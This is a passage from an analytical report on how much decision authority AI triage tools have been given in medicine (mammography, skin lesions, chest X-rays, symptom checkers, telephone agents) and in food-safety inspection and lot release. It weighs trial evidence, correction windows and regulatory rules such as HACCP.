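Other comparisons of tools with nurses give mixed results. Researchers compared a model with more than 500 nurses at predicting which patients would be admitted, using nearly 50,000 visits to seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York (*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). According to the medical reference service epocrates, the model's sensitivity was 70.8% and the nurses' was 64.8%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not help. A wrong prediction mostly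 means that a bed is not ready, which staff can fix later the same day.

A triage tool for eye emergencies did slightly worse than nurses at catching urgent cases, the measure that matters most. *Current landscape and research gaps in artificial intelligence for ophthalmic nursing* reports that the tool caught 94.5% of urgent cases and nurses caught 96.4%, while the tool correctly cleared 42.4% of non-urgent cases and nurses cleared 25.1%. The tool would therefore miss 19 more patients per 1,000 urgent cases and raise 173 fewer false alarms per 1,000 non-urgent cases. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how many of the missed patients would lose sight before anyone noticed.

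*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* makes the most dramatic claim and the least believable one. It compared 6,000 patients triaged with AI support with 6,000 triaged on each of two standard scales, and found that the odds of death were 61% lower with AI support than with one of the scales. Faster sorting alone is unlikely to prevent so many deaths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or their care are a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

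### Duke's telephone agent

In December 2026 Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina announced that it would extend an AI voice agent to the nurse triage lines at all eight of its locations. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Ellipsis Health's agent, Sage, answers calls, collects details and separates administrative requests from clinical ones. Unless someone confirms each routing decision, the routing is A3, even though nurses still make the clinical decisions about the calls they receive.

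*AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports a fall in nurse triage workload from 75% to 26% of calls and a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year. Yesil gives no rate of missed symptoms, but argues that services should track whether the agent escalates the right patients. His example is a low-grade fever, which can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. Guidelines for such infections call for antibiotics within about an hour of reaching hospital, so there can be very little time to correct a missed escalation.

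Of every 1,000 calls, 490 that used to go straight to a nurse no longer do. Some of those callers may still reach a nurse after the agent has taken their details, so the service needs to measure delay as well as wrong routing. Nurses could review recordings of a random sample of the diverted calls. If they found no missed symptoms in 300 recordings, the error rate could still be as high as 1% of diverted calls by the rule of three, or about five in every 1,000 calls to the line.

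The agent's task may also grow. Ellipsis Health has announced a partnership with Clearstep, a maker of symptom-checking software, that lets Sage assess symptoms during a conversation. The announcement concerns the company's customers in general, not Duke specifically. But a hospital that had approved an agent for separating appointment requests from reports of symptoms would need new evidence before letting it judge how serious the symptoms were.

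### Mammograms with one reader or two

Breast screening has much stronger evidence. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they can readily hand part of the work to AI. The Swedish MASAI trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the readers. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

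About 90% of examinations had one reader, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading workload. The AI's choice of one reader or two is at A3 because nobody approves it for each woman. The reading stays at A1 because a radiologist decides every case.

A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss at screening can later appear as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. Some interval cancers were not missed, because they were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed. Random assignment should make such cancers about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancer rates would reflect the screening method.

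Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results for 105,915 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers that were large or advanced | 38 | 48 |
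| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%, which would have meant about 19 more cases among the 53,000 women in the AI group. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI. This result narrowly met the 20% limit, but it did not establish the 12% reduction described in news reports.

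The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. In trials like this, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If AI had found its extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so around two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

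Non-randomised comparisons from routine programmes show similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens in Denmark after the introduction of AI, while reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

How work is divided between AI and human readers affects both the workload saved and the number of cancers missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several arrangements for a British service. Using AI as the second reader for a subset of cases saved 44% of the workload and missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious version saved 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too small to choose between them, but the results suggest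 that a service can keep most of the savings without using the most aggressive setting.

People can also overrule the software wrongly. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* replaced one of two readers with AI in the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres. When the AI and the remaining reader disagreed, other readers settled the case. They correctly dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed its warnings for some women who later turned out to have cancer. Long-term follow-up revealed these errors, which a service would have missed if it had counted every overruled alarm as the tool's mistake.

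### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial went further and let software clear women without a radiologist. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in Córdoba's public screening programme. The software labelled low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Under the plan in the trial's registration, on CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, people would read only examinations scoring above 7.

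The trial enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Reading workload fell by 63.6%. Two radiologists still read every examination the AI did not clear, so the AI must have cleared roughly 20,000 women. Cancer detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 per 1,000 to about 7.3. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that recalls for further tests rose by around 14%.

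The design protected participants by putting every mammogram through both the new strategy and standard double reading. Two radiologists therefore still looked at the mammograms the AI had cleared. If they saw a cancer, the researchers recorded a miss, and the woman did not have to wait for symptoms. In effect, the researchers ran a silent trial of the autonomous decision alongside ordinary care.

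However, a rise in total detection does not prove that it is safe for the AI to clear women. A net gain of 30 detected cancers could consist of 40 extra cancers found among the high-risk examinations and ten missed among those the AI cleared. The extra detections would not help the ten women whose cancers were missed. The trial's primary outcomes were workload, detection and recall, which do not capture cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists could see. Those cancers emerge only over the following two years, as they did in MASAI.

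Earlier modelling shows how quickly misses can rise as software clears a larger share. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports the proportion of screen-detected cancers that a programme would have lost by leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms unread:

| Share of mammograms that no radiologist reads | Share of screen-detected cancers missed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0% |
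| 70% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2.6% |

At Córdoba's original detection rate, a programme screening 100,000 women would miss about two of 630 cancers at the 70% setting and 16 at the 80% setting. Going from 70% to 80% would therefore add about 14 missed cancers, seven times as many as going from 60% to 70%. A manager who is short of radiologists will still be tempted to choose the 80% setting.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

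Software already discharges patients in parts of the NHS. GPs refer people with suspicious moles on an urgent pathway, where a photographer or nurse takes magnified images of the lesion. DERM, a tool from the British company Skin Analytics, classifies the images. At some hospitals, if DERM rates a lesion as harmless, the patient can leave the pathway without a dermatologist looking at the lesion. This is an example of A3 autonomy.

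Services reached this stage gradually. Thomas and colleagues reported in 2023 on 14,500 patients at two NHS hospitals, where specialists could still check the lesions that DERM rated suitable for discharge. Among 8,571 lesions with confirmed outcomes, DERM identified between 95% and 100% of melanomas, depending on the site and software version. The newer version rated 15% to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge.

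Sensitivity is the right measure here because most referred lesions are harmless. If 200 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas, a system with 95% sensitivity would miss ten of them. An audit that depends on patients coming back would find those ten slowly, as the lesions changed.

DERM received certification in 2025 under the European Union's highest risk class for medical devices. In the same year NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended it for three years for adults whom a GP has already referred to the urgent pathway. During that time, hospitals must collect further evidence specified by NICE, including how accurate the tool is on black and brown skin. The software must also meet the NHS's standards for digital tools. The recommendation stages autonomy through a time limit, and it would be stronger if it also set a numerical miss rate at which discharge without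 a dermatologist automatically stops.

Autonomous chest X-ray reporting is a broader task, because a normal report rules out many diseases at once. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which issues reports only for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists reread the images to establish the right answer.

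ChestLink flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a miss rate of 0.9%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal X-rays. But ChestLink cleared just 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of all the X-rays. Including the ten abnormal X-rays it missed, it would have issued 130 normal reports, and one in 13 of these would have overlooked something, usually something minor. The test was retrospective, so no patient was sent home because of these reports.

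Some tuberculosis programmes use similar software with fewer safeguards. Brown and Yamoah cite guidance that allows its use in remote places with no internet access and no trained reader. In an early validation in Tanzania, the software had an 84% chance of scoring a person with culture-confirmed tuberculosis above one without the disease. In Zambia, a study at three health facilities between 2021 and 2023 found that a newer system matched radiologists. Studies can reliably find missed cases with laboratory cultures, but a clinic that uses the software because it has no laboratory or radiologist may have no way to find the cases it misses.

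### Symptom checkers and chatbots

Symptom checkers advise patients before any clinician is involved. Nobody authorises the individual recommendations, so advice to stay at home is A3 in the same sense as ending a call, even though the tools look advisory. Millions of people have used them. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rwanda's national service alone delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023.

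There is far less evidence from actual patients. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies in primary care up to November 2025 and found four, all of which tested fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or chatbots.

| Country | Patients in the accuracy comparison | Main result on misses | How researchers looked for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 877 | 17.2% rated less urgent than by a nurse | Nurse triage |
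| Canada | 300 in primary care, 281 in emergency departments | 2% under-triaged, no emergency missed | Physician triage |
| Netherlands | 126 | 11% under-triaged, none life-threatening | Telephone nurse triage |
| United States | Not reported as one figure | 2 of 16 emergency visits missed | Emergency visits within 48 hours |

The Finnish study reported a 17.2% under-triage rate and a 97.6% "safe" rate. It counted under-triage as safe unless the tool had suggested self-care or non-urgent care to a patient the nurse considered urgent. The researchers reviewed all 21 such cases and did not find that any had endangered the patient. In Canada, the tool recognised all ten emergencies in the sample, but a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would still have about a 6% chance of recognising all ten.

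The American study judged ratings by what patients did next, so it did not have to treat a nurse's opinion as the truth. But people who read that they do not need emergency care may stay home as a result, and a dangerous case among them would then count as correctly rated. Averaging the studies does not help much, because the pooled safe rate of 91% calculated by Alamoudi and colleagues has a confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. None of the four studies assessed adverse events or checked whether the tools were less accurate for particular groups of patients.

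Symptom checkers can still change behaviour for the better. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which people were less uncertain after using one and used health services more appropriately. That would be useful to a service with too many minor visits, but average appropriateness is weak evidence about the few users who are in danger.

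The main 2026 result for consumer chatbots comes from a structured test in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways to get 960 answers. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, it often recommended less urgent care when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

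Only some of the 60 cases were emergencies, so the 52% figure comes from a small number of distinct situations. It also applies to the product as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI can change the underlying model at any time. Even so, the pattern of failures is worrying for the woman with the odd feeling in her chest, who does not have textbook symptoms and may well be playing them down.

Language models have done much better in other tests. INFORMS (2026) describes one in which a model assigned emergency urgency levels to 100 handbook cases. It chose the exact level 56% of the time, compared with 59% for people, and under-triaged only two cases. That 2% is not directly comparable with the 52%, because it is a share of all cases rather than of emergencies. The handbook cases may also have been easier for the model, since they describe the relevant facts in clinical language and a published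 handbook may have been in its training data.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* offers a better test because it compared ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with nurses on real children arriving at an emergency department. ChatGPT 4o recognised severe cases better than the nurses did but also over-triaged more often, while nurses did better with children who had chronic conditions. Both models are now old, so their exact scores matter less than the finding that nurses and software were weaker with different groups of children, which makes a second reader useful.

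A study's method for finding triage errors can miss the most serious ones. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* compared ratings by GPT-4 and an emergency physician for the same patients in Riyadh. When the two disagreed, a consultant reviewed the case without knowing who had given which rating. Nobody reviewed the cases where they agreed, so the study could not find high-risk patients whom both had rated as low urgency.

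### What autonomy has followed

The table below compares the main cases by the features that should determine how much authority a tool has. The correction windows are rough judgements because they depend on the disease.

| Tool | Level | Correction window | Later check | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department advice | A1 | Minutes to hours | Staff can see the patient | Broad |
| Duke's call routing | A3 | An hour or so for a serious infection | The caller rings again | Broad |
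| One or two mammogram readers | A3 | Months | A radiologist reads every scan | Narrow |
| Clearing mammograms | A3, within a trial | Months | Double reading during the trial, the next screening round afterwards | Narrow |
| Discharging skin lesions | A3 | Weeks to months | The patient notices a change | Narrow |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | A3 | Hours to months | The doctor who ordered the X-ray | Broad for an image |
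| Tuberculosis screening without a reader | A3 | Weeks, while others may catch it | Often none | Narrow |
| Consumer chatbots | A3 in effect | Minutes to months | None unless the user seeks care | Very broad |

Mammography fits the theory best. The question is narrow, the disease usually progresses over months, and many misses show up in cancer records within two years. Researchers also increased the software's authority in a sensible order. They first let it choose how many radiologists read each mammogram, then tested whether it could replace them while radiologists still read everything. Two years is too long for some women, though, because a fast-growing tumour can spread before the next screening round and the miss may be found too late to correct.

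*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, despite this evidence, screening programmes have not widely adopted modern AI. It calls for more evidence on interval cancers in large and diverse populations. Consumer chatbots have a far broader task, no dependable later check and much weaker results, yet anyone can already ask one about chest pain. They reached the public without a health service deciding how much authority to give them, so the safety features in the table had little chance to influence the outcome.

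Staff shortages explain much of the rest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the MASAI researchers argue their results could justify using AI particularly where health workers are scarce. A main reason for the NHS's interest in DERM is that it has too few dermatologists to handle urgent referrals. The benefit Duke has published is saved nurse time, and the tuberculosis software exists largely because some clinics have nobody to read an X-ray.

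A staff shortage is a legitimate reason to delegate. If nobody would otherwise read the X-ray for a month, a tool that misses one case in ten could prevent a great deal of illness. Comparing it with an expert radiologist, as most validation studies do, would then underrate it. But the same shortage removes the people who would catch its errors, which shrinks the correction window just as the tool gains authority. Emergency departments, by contrast, have nurses, doctors and ECGs on hand to correct a wrong rating, and they have mostly kept their tools at A1.

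Shortages are therefore a much better reason to delegate some actions than others. A tuberculosis programme without radiologists can reasonably let software send people for a sputum test, because a false alarm means an unneeded test and a few anxious days. If the software also tells people with a persistent cough that their X-ray is clear, the programme needs a further step that does not depend on a specialist, such as an appointment two weeks later at which a health worker asks whether the cough has gone. The programme would have to pay for that appointment out of what the software saves.

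## Food-safety triage

Food agencies have too few inspectors, much as clinics have too few specialists. FDA regulates most imported food as well as medical devices. In 2023 it handled 15 million import lines, each a single product within a shipment. That was 74% more than a decade earlier, according to FDA's *Needle in a Haystack*. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes a few inspectors at a port choosing five to seven containers a day to examine or sample.

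Software can help decide where to inspect, which warnings to follow up, and whether to release a food lot. In the table, A2 means a person approves each action, and A3 means the software acts alone within set limits.

| Decision | If the tool wrongly rates something safe | What still protects the consumer | Reasonable ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which premises or imports to inspect | An inspector goes elsewhere | The business's own controls and later inspections | A3 |
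| Which alerts to investigate | A warning goes unanswered | Routine tests, if they happen to cover the product | A3 to open an investigation, A2 to dismiss a serious warning |
| Whether to release a lot | Contaminated food goes on sale | A recall, for whatever nobody has eaten | A3 to hold, A2 to release |

A useless tool does little damage when it only chooses which shipments to inspect. Suppose 34 of 1,000 shipments are contaminated and inspectors can check 50. Picking at random would find 1.7 contaminated shipments on average, and so would a tool whose scores were random. Suppose instead that a plant cultures all 1,000 lots and catches 90% of the contaminated ones, so three or four reach the shops. If it stopped culturing and let the same tool choose 50 lots to hold, about 32 contaminated lots would reach the shops.

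The argument holds only while the number of inspections stays the same. If an agency cuts inspections because it trusts the tool, choosing where to inspect in effect releases everything else. A tool can also do worse than random selection by steering inspectors away from a dangerous supplier. Some inspections should therefore stay random, which also gives the agency inspection results for places the tool rates safe.

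### FDA's import screening

FDA already lets software make some of these decisions. PREDICT, a rules engine, scores each import line on the product, its country of origin, the firm's record and similar facts. In a privacy assessment, FDA (2026) states that PREDICT releases lines of relatively low risk without further review and sends the others to staff. This is A3 autonomy, although FDA says the system uses no AI. Fixed rules are easier to understand than a trained model, but their miss rate matters just as much. Release means only that FDA has decided not to examine the food, and the importer remains responsible for it.

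FDA's machine-learning models have less authority. They estimate the chance that a sample of a given food from a given supplier will break the rules on a particular hazard, and staff decide what to sample. FDA began in 2019 with a test on past seafood shipments. It ran a second phase from February to July 2021 (FDA, 2021) and started a third in August 2022 (FDA, 2022).

Each model has to pass three stages. Developers first train it on 80% of the historical data and test it on the rest. They then set its predictions aside while inspectors sample as usual, and afterwards compare the predictions with the sampling results. This second stage is a silent trial, though FDA calls it "retrospective". Field staff see the predictions only in the third stage.

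The table gives the silent-trial results up to October 2023. FDA published all the columns except the last, which follows from the others.

| Model | Samples | Violation rate, all samples | Violation rate, flagged samples | Accuracy | Share of violations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous bacteria, imports | 3,726 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 73% | about 43% |
| Toxic elements, imports | 1,355 | 11.4% | 18.3% | 78% | about 27% |
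| Decomposed seafood, imports | 2,133 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 73% | about 71% |
| Unapproved antibiotics in seafood, imports | 977 | 4.4% | 11.1% | 91% | about 15% |
| Inspections of US facilities | 2,786 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 83% | about 44% |

For bacteria, 3.4% of 3,726 samples is about 127 violations, and 73% accuracy means about 1,006 errors. These figures imply that the model flagged roughly 990 samples, of which 54 were violations, and missed the other 73 violations. The antibiotics model has the highest accuracy but the lowest catch rate, because it flags very few samples.

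These results are useful for choosing what to sample. The flagged samples were 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to be violations as the average sample, even though FDA staff and PREDICT had already targeted the sampling. But the results would be a very poor basis for releasing food, because the bacteria model would let through 57% of the violations if it cleared everything it had not flagged.

The seafood decomposition model also performed about as expected outside the laboratory. On historical data, it caught 74% of violations and cleared 72% of acceptable samples. At a violation rate of 4.6%, this would make 11.4% of flagged samples violations, and in the silent trial 11.3% were.

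However, a silent trial can test the models only on shipments that somebody samples. A later version of FDA's *Needle in a Haystack* reports that 35% of the supply chains the models flagged had never been sampled. The models could be most useful for these supply chains, but that is also where there is the least evidence that they work.

FDA designed the third phase of its seafood pilot as an experiment. It divides 2,000 samples into four groups according to whether only PREDICT, only the new model, both or neither would have chosen them, and the officers who collect the samples don't know which group each belongs to. Half the samples are tested for bacteria and half for decomposition. If the silent-trial rates are right, comparing 500 samples the model would have chosen with 500 it wouldn't have would almost certainly show its benefit for decomposition. For bacteria, the chance of a clear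 result would be little more than one in three, because violations are rarer and the model's gain is smaller.

By 2024, FDA was reporting that flagged samples violated the rules at two to five times the baseline rate, and that prospective results matched or beat those of the silent trials. It credited the models with finding 175 violative samples, representing 68 million kilograms of food, and calculated that this had spared 13.6 million people from harm. It got that figure by dividing the weight into half-kilogram servings and assuming that one in ten would have made somebody ill.

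That estimate is not credible. It would be more than a quarter of the 48 million foodborne illnesses that CDC has estimated for the whole country in a year. A violation for antibiotic residue or lead does not make one diner in ten ill, and a contaminated sample does not mean that every serving is contaminated. The declared value of the food was $7.3 million, or 11 cents a kilogram, which suggests that the weight is also wrong.

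Even the count of additional violations is uncertain. The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Food Supply* (2025) records an FDA analyst's estimate of 175 additional violations in fiscal year 2024, while the UN report gives 184 for the fourth quarter of 2024 alone. The UN report counts samples that inspectors took mainly because of the model, some of which they might have taken anyway. The factorial experiment is a better way to find out how many violations were truly additional.

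### Restaurant inspections in Chicago and Boston

Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food premises, most of them twice a year. Since 2015 a model has scored them by the chance of a critical violation, such as food at an unsafe temperature, and the head of food protection uses the scores to schedule inspections. Inspectors still visit every establishment, so if the model underestimates the risk at one, its inspection is only delayed.

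The city tested the model by reordering 1,637 past inspections from September and October 2014. In this simulation, inspectors reached restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) points out that the simulation assumes an inspector would have found the same violation on any date. That assumption is doubtful because temperature violations are more common in summer. The change in timing also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and some restaurants with critical violations moved later in the schedule.

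Kannan and colleagues then looked for a benefit in real inspections. If the model led inspectors to problems sooner, they should have found fewer problems on visits prompted by complaints. Instead, they found more on both routine and complaint visits after 2015. Inspectors may have become stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed, so nobody can tell from these records whether the model helped.

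The re-analysis also showed that the model had mostly learned which inspectors visit which restaurants. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. One group cited critical violations in 41% of visits and another in about 2%. In the model, switching a restaurant from the most lenient group to the strictest multiplies the predicted odds of a violation by more than 17, while a critical violation at the previous inspection multiplies them by only 1.5.

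*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) compared restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited, and confirmed that the difference came from the inspectors. Because each inspector works in only part of the city, the model's schedule moved up inspections across whole districts with strict inspectors. Under that schedule, inspectors in two of the city's nine regions would have found critical violations at least ten days later than the citywide average. Retraining the model to be fairer helped somewhat, but two simpler changes worked better. One was to hide the inspector's identity when the model makes its predictions, and the other was to use the scores to reorder each inspector's visits rather than visits across the whole city.

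A similar flaw would be far more serious in lot release. A model trained on a lenient quality manager's records would learn to treat her lots as clean and release them.

Boston tried algorithmic scheduling of restaurant inspections in early 2016. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of three ways to choose restaurants: the inspectors' own judgement, a simple average of each restaurant's past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. The city mixed the top choices from all three in random order and gave each inspector a single list, without saying that algorithms had chosen some of the restaurants.

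*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), the fuller working paper, scores violations by severity, from one point for a building defect to five for a problem like failed refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, and those that an algorithm had chosen averaged about five points more. The simple-average algorithm did as well as the machine-learning model, though the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

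Most of this gain never materialised, because inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves. They completed 361 of the 1,042 visits on their lists. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) concluded in the published version that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other aims, such as shorter journeys, and that these overrides did not improve outcomes overall.

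The Boston pilot is good evidence for moving this decision above A1, because human discretion eliminated the benefit and a bad choice of restaurant wastes only an inspection. The inspectors chose which recommended restaurants to visit, which may have distorted the comparison, although the researchers found little sign that this explained the whole gap. A city could make the tool's list binding for most visits, let inspectors choose some of the rest, and select the others at random.

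### Deciding which warnings to follow

Unlike inspection tools, which start from a list of places, alert tools start from scattered and mostly meaningless signals, such as a supplier's odd laboratory result or a news report from another country.

The agricultural company Cargill built its Hazard Alert System after a November 2020 recall of locust bean gum (a thickener) contaminated with ethylene oxide. Sean Leighton, Cargill's head of food safety, said the warning signs had existed but were spread across the research, trading, regulatory and sales departments. Food Processing's *AI Helped Cargill Avoid 41 Food Safety Incidents* reports his claim at a May 2026 conference that AI-assisted technologies had helped the company avoid 41 incidents in a year and a half.

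This is the company's own account. It includes no definition of an incident, no count of false alarms, and no estimate of how many of the 41 incidents Cargill's staff would have caught anyway. Cargill could make the claim testable by running the system on its records from before November 2020 and reporting whether the locust bean gum stood out, and how many harmless ingredients stood out as much.

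Chicago has tried FINDER, an alert tool that used Google searches and location data to flag restaurants whose recent visitors had looked up symptoms of food poisoning. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors found critical violations at 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged between November 2016 and March 2017, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. But FINDER prompted only 132 inspections, which found critical violations at about 69 restaurants, while 9,495 routine inspections found them at more than 2,100. FINDER can also flag a restaurant only after people fall ill, so it can protect only later customers. Routine inspections would have to continue even if every alert were right.

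Alert tools may also fail when they are used in another country. A public veterinary institute in Italy trained models to predict a *Listeria* sample's food source from its genes, to help investigators trace outbreaks. Accuracy was promising on balanced American data but fell sharply on Italian samples. The institute then narrowed the question to whether the source was meat or something else, and accuracy rose to 85%. According to the UN report, the tool now gives the national laboratory a quick first indication.

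A tool can safely open an investigation by itself, as long as false alarms don't overwhelm the investigators. Dismissing a warning is riskier because nothing further happens, and the company may never connect the warning with later illness. Nobody can read every news item that a global monitoring system discards, so people have to audit a sample instead. But a person should decide how to handle a warning about an ingredient already in the company's warehouse.

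Warnings also have to lead to action. A speaker at the National Academies workshop noted that the Boar's Head plant had more than 100 violations on record in a year and stayed open. Another alert would have added little unless it triggered some kind of stoppage. A tool could do this if it were allowed to place lots on hold after a set number of related violations.

### Release and recall

Once a lot is on sale, the harm a recall can still prevent depends on how much of the food people have already eaten and how much of the rest is removed.

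Suppose the corned beef reaches shops three days after production and people eat it at a steady rate until its shelf life ends on day 60. Suppose also that shops and households return or throw away 80% of what is left when they hear of a recall.

| When the plant learns of the contamination | Already eaten | Removed by the recall | Missed by the recall and still eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | 0% | 100%, without a recall | 0% |
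| Day 5 | 4% | 77% | 19% |
| Day 23 | 35% | 52% | 13% |
| Day 45 | 74% | 21% | 5% |

If *Listeria* has kept growing in the refrigerated meat, the last portions are the most dangerous, so a recall on day 23 prevents somewhat more than 52% of the harm. The 80% is optimistic, however, and if the public ignored the announcement, most of the remaining food would stay in circulation.

The source of the warning matters as much as the date. A routine test can reveal contamination within days. If the first sign is someone falling ill, most of this lot will be gone before investigators recognise an outbreak, so a recall will mainly protect people from later lots that the same dirty slicer contaminated. For a chicken salad that people eat within five days, a recall prompted by illness would recover almost nothing.

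The safest way to use a prediction here is to let it add a hold but never remove one. The plant would release a lot only if the cooking records were in order, the culture was negative and the tool had raised no concern. A false alarm would use up shelf life and storage space, and a contaminated lot would be released only if all three checks missed it. This saves less than replacing the laboratory with the tool would, but it keeps the plant's existing protection.

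### Why the business remains responsible

Food law in the United States, the European Union and the UK relies heavily on hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A business lists the hazards in its process and identifies the steps where it can control them. At each critical control point it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks that the limit is met, corrects failures and keeps records. The business also has to check regularly that the system works.

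US rules for meat plants also require a review just before shipping. The plant must check the lot's records to confirm that it met every critical limit or dealt properly with any failure. Where practicable, someone other than the person who made the records does this and signs. An AI tool could assemble the records and point out gaps, but the rule is written for a person to make the final check, so A2 is in effect the highest level of autonomy allowed for release.

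The UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) regulates food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its independent advisers, the FSA Science Council, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025) that "all safety critical decisions should be made by humans", including those at HACCP decision points and in official inspections. The Council wants each business to name a competent person who is responsible for the safety process, and to keep logs that separate the AI's outputs from human decisions.

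The report makes six recommendations to the agency:

- Publish guidance for businesses on using AI responsibly.
- Monitor how businesses use AI and what effects it has.
- Promote reliable, shared data and common data standards.
- Support independent standards and an industry-led code of practice.
- Work with regulators in other fields.
- Commission research on how people behave when they work with AI.

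Taken literally, the Council's principle rules out equipment that has protected people for decades. A milk pasteuriser has a valve that automatically sends back milk that has not reached the required temperature. No employee approves each diversion, and waiting for approval would be dangerous. The valve compares a direct measurement with a fixed limit, and if it fails, it sends the milk back. A model that predicts contamination from cleaning records has neither safeguard, so the principle makes better sense as a rule about predictions that permit food to be released.

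Participants in the Council's own workshop were also less absolute. FSA Science Council records their proposal to start software that looks for disease in carcasses with supervised trials and then increase its autonomy in stages, each with success measures fixed beforehand. They wanted human inspectors to shadow the software for at least six months so that rare diseases would turn up. They also warned of "automation creep", in which a tool gradually takes over decisions that nobody has formally given it. Their staged plan would guard against this better than a general ban, because someone would have to record each increase in autonomy.

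Participants were also sceptical of records. An experienced auditor may notice that a log supposedly filled in by several shifts was all written with the same pen, while software may accept it as genuine. A tool that releases corned beef based on cleaning logs would have this weakness, whereas a laboratory culture would not because it doesn't rely on the logs.

The FSA Science Council insists that suppliers must validate their tools, but that food businesses cannot transfer legal responsibility for compliance to them. In Britain, a business accused of selling unsafe food can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Buying a reputable tool would be weak evidence of this if nobody had checked how it performed on the plant's own products. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975) that executives can be criminally liable for legal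 violations involving FDA-regulated food if they had the authority to prevent them, even without personal wrongdoing.

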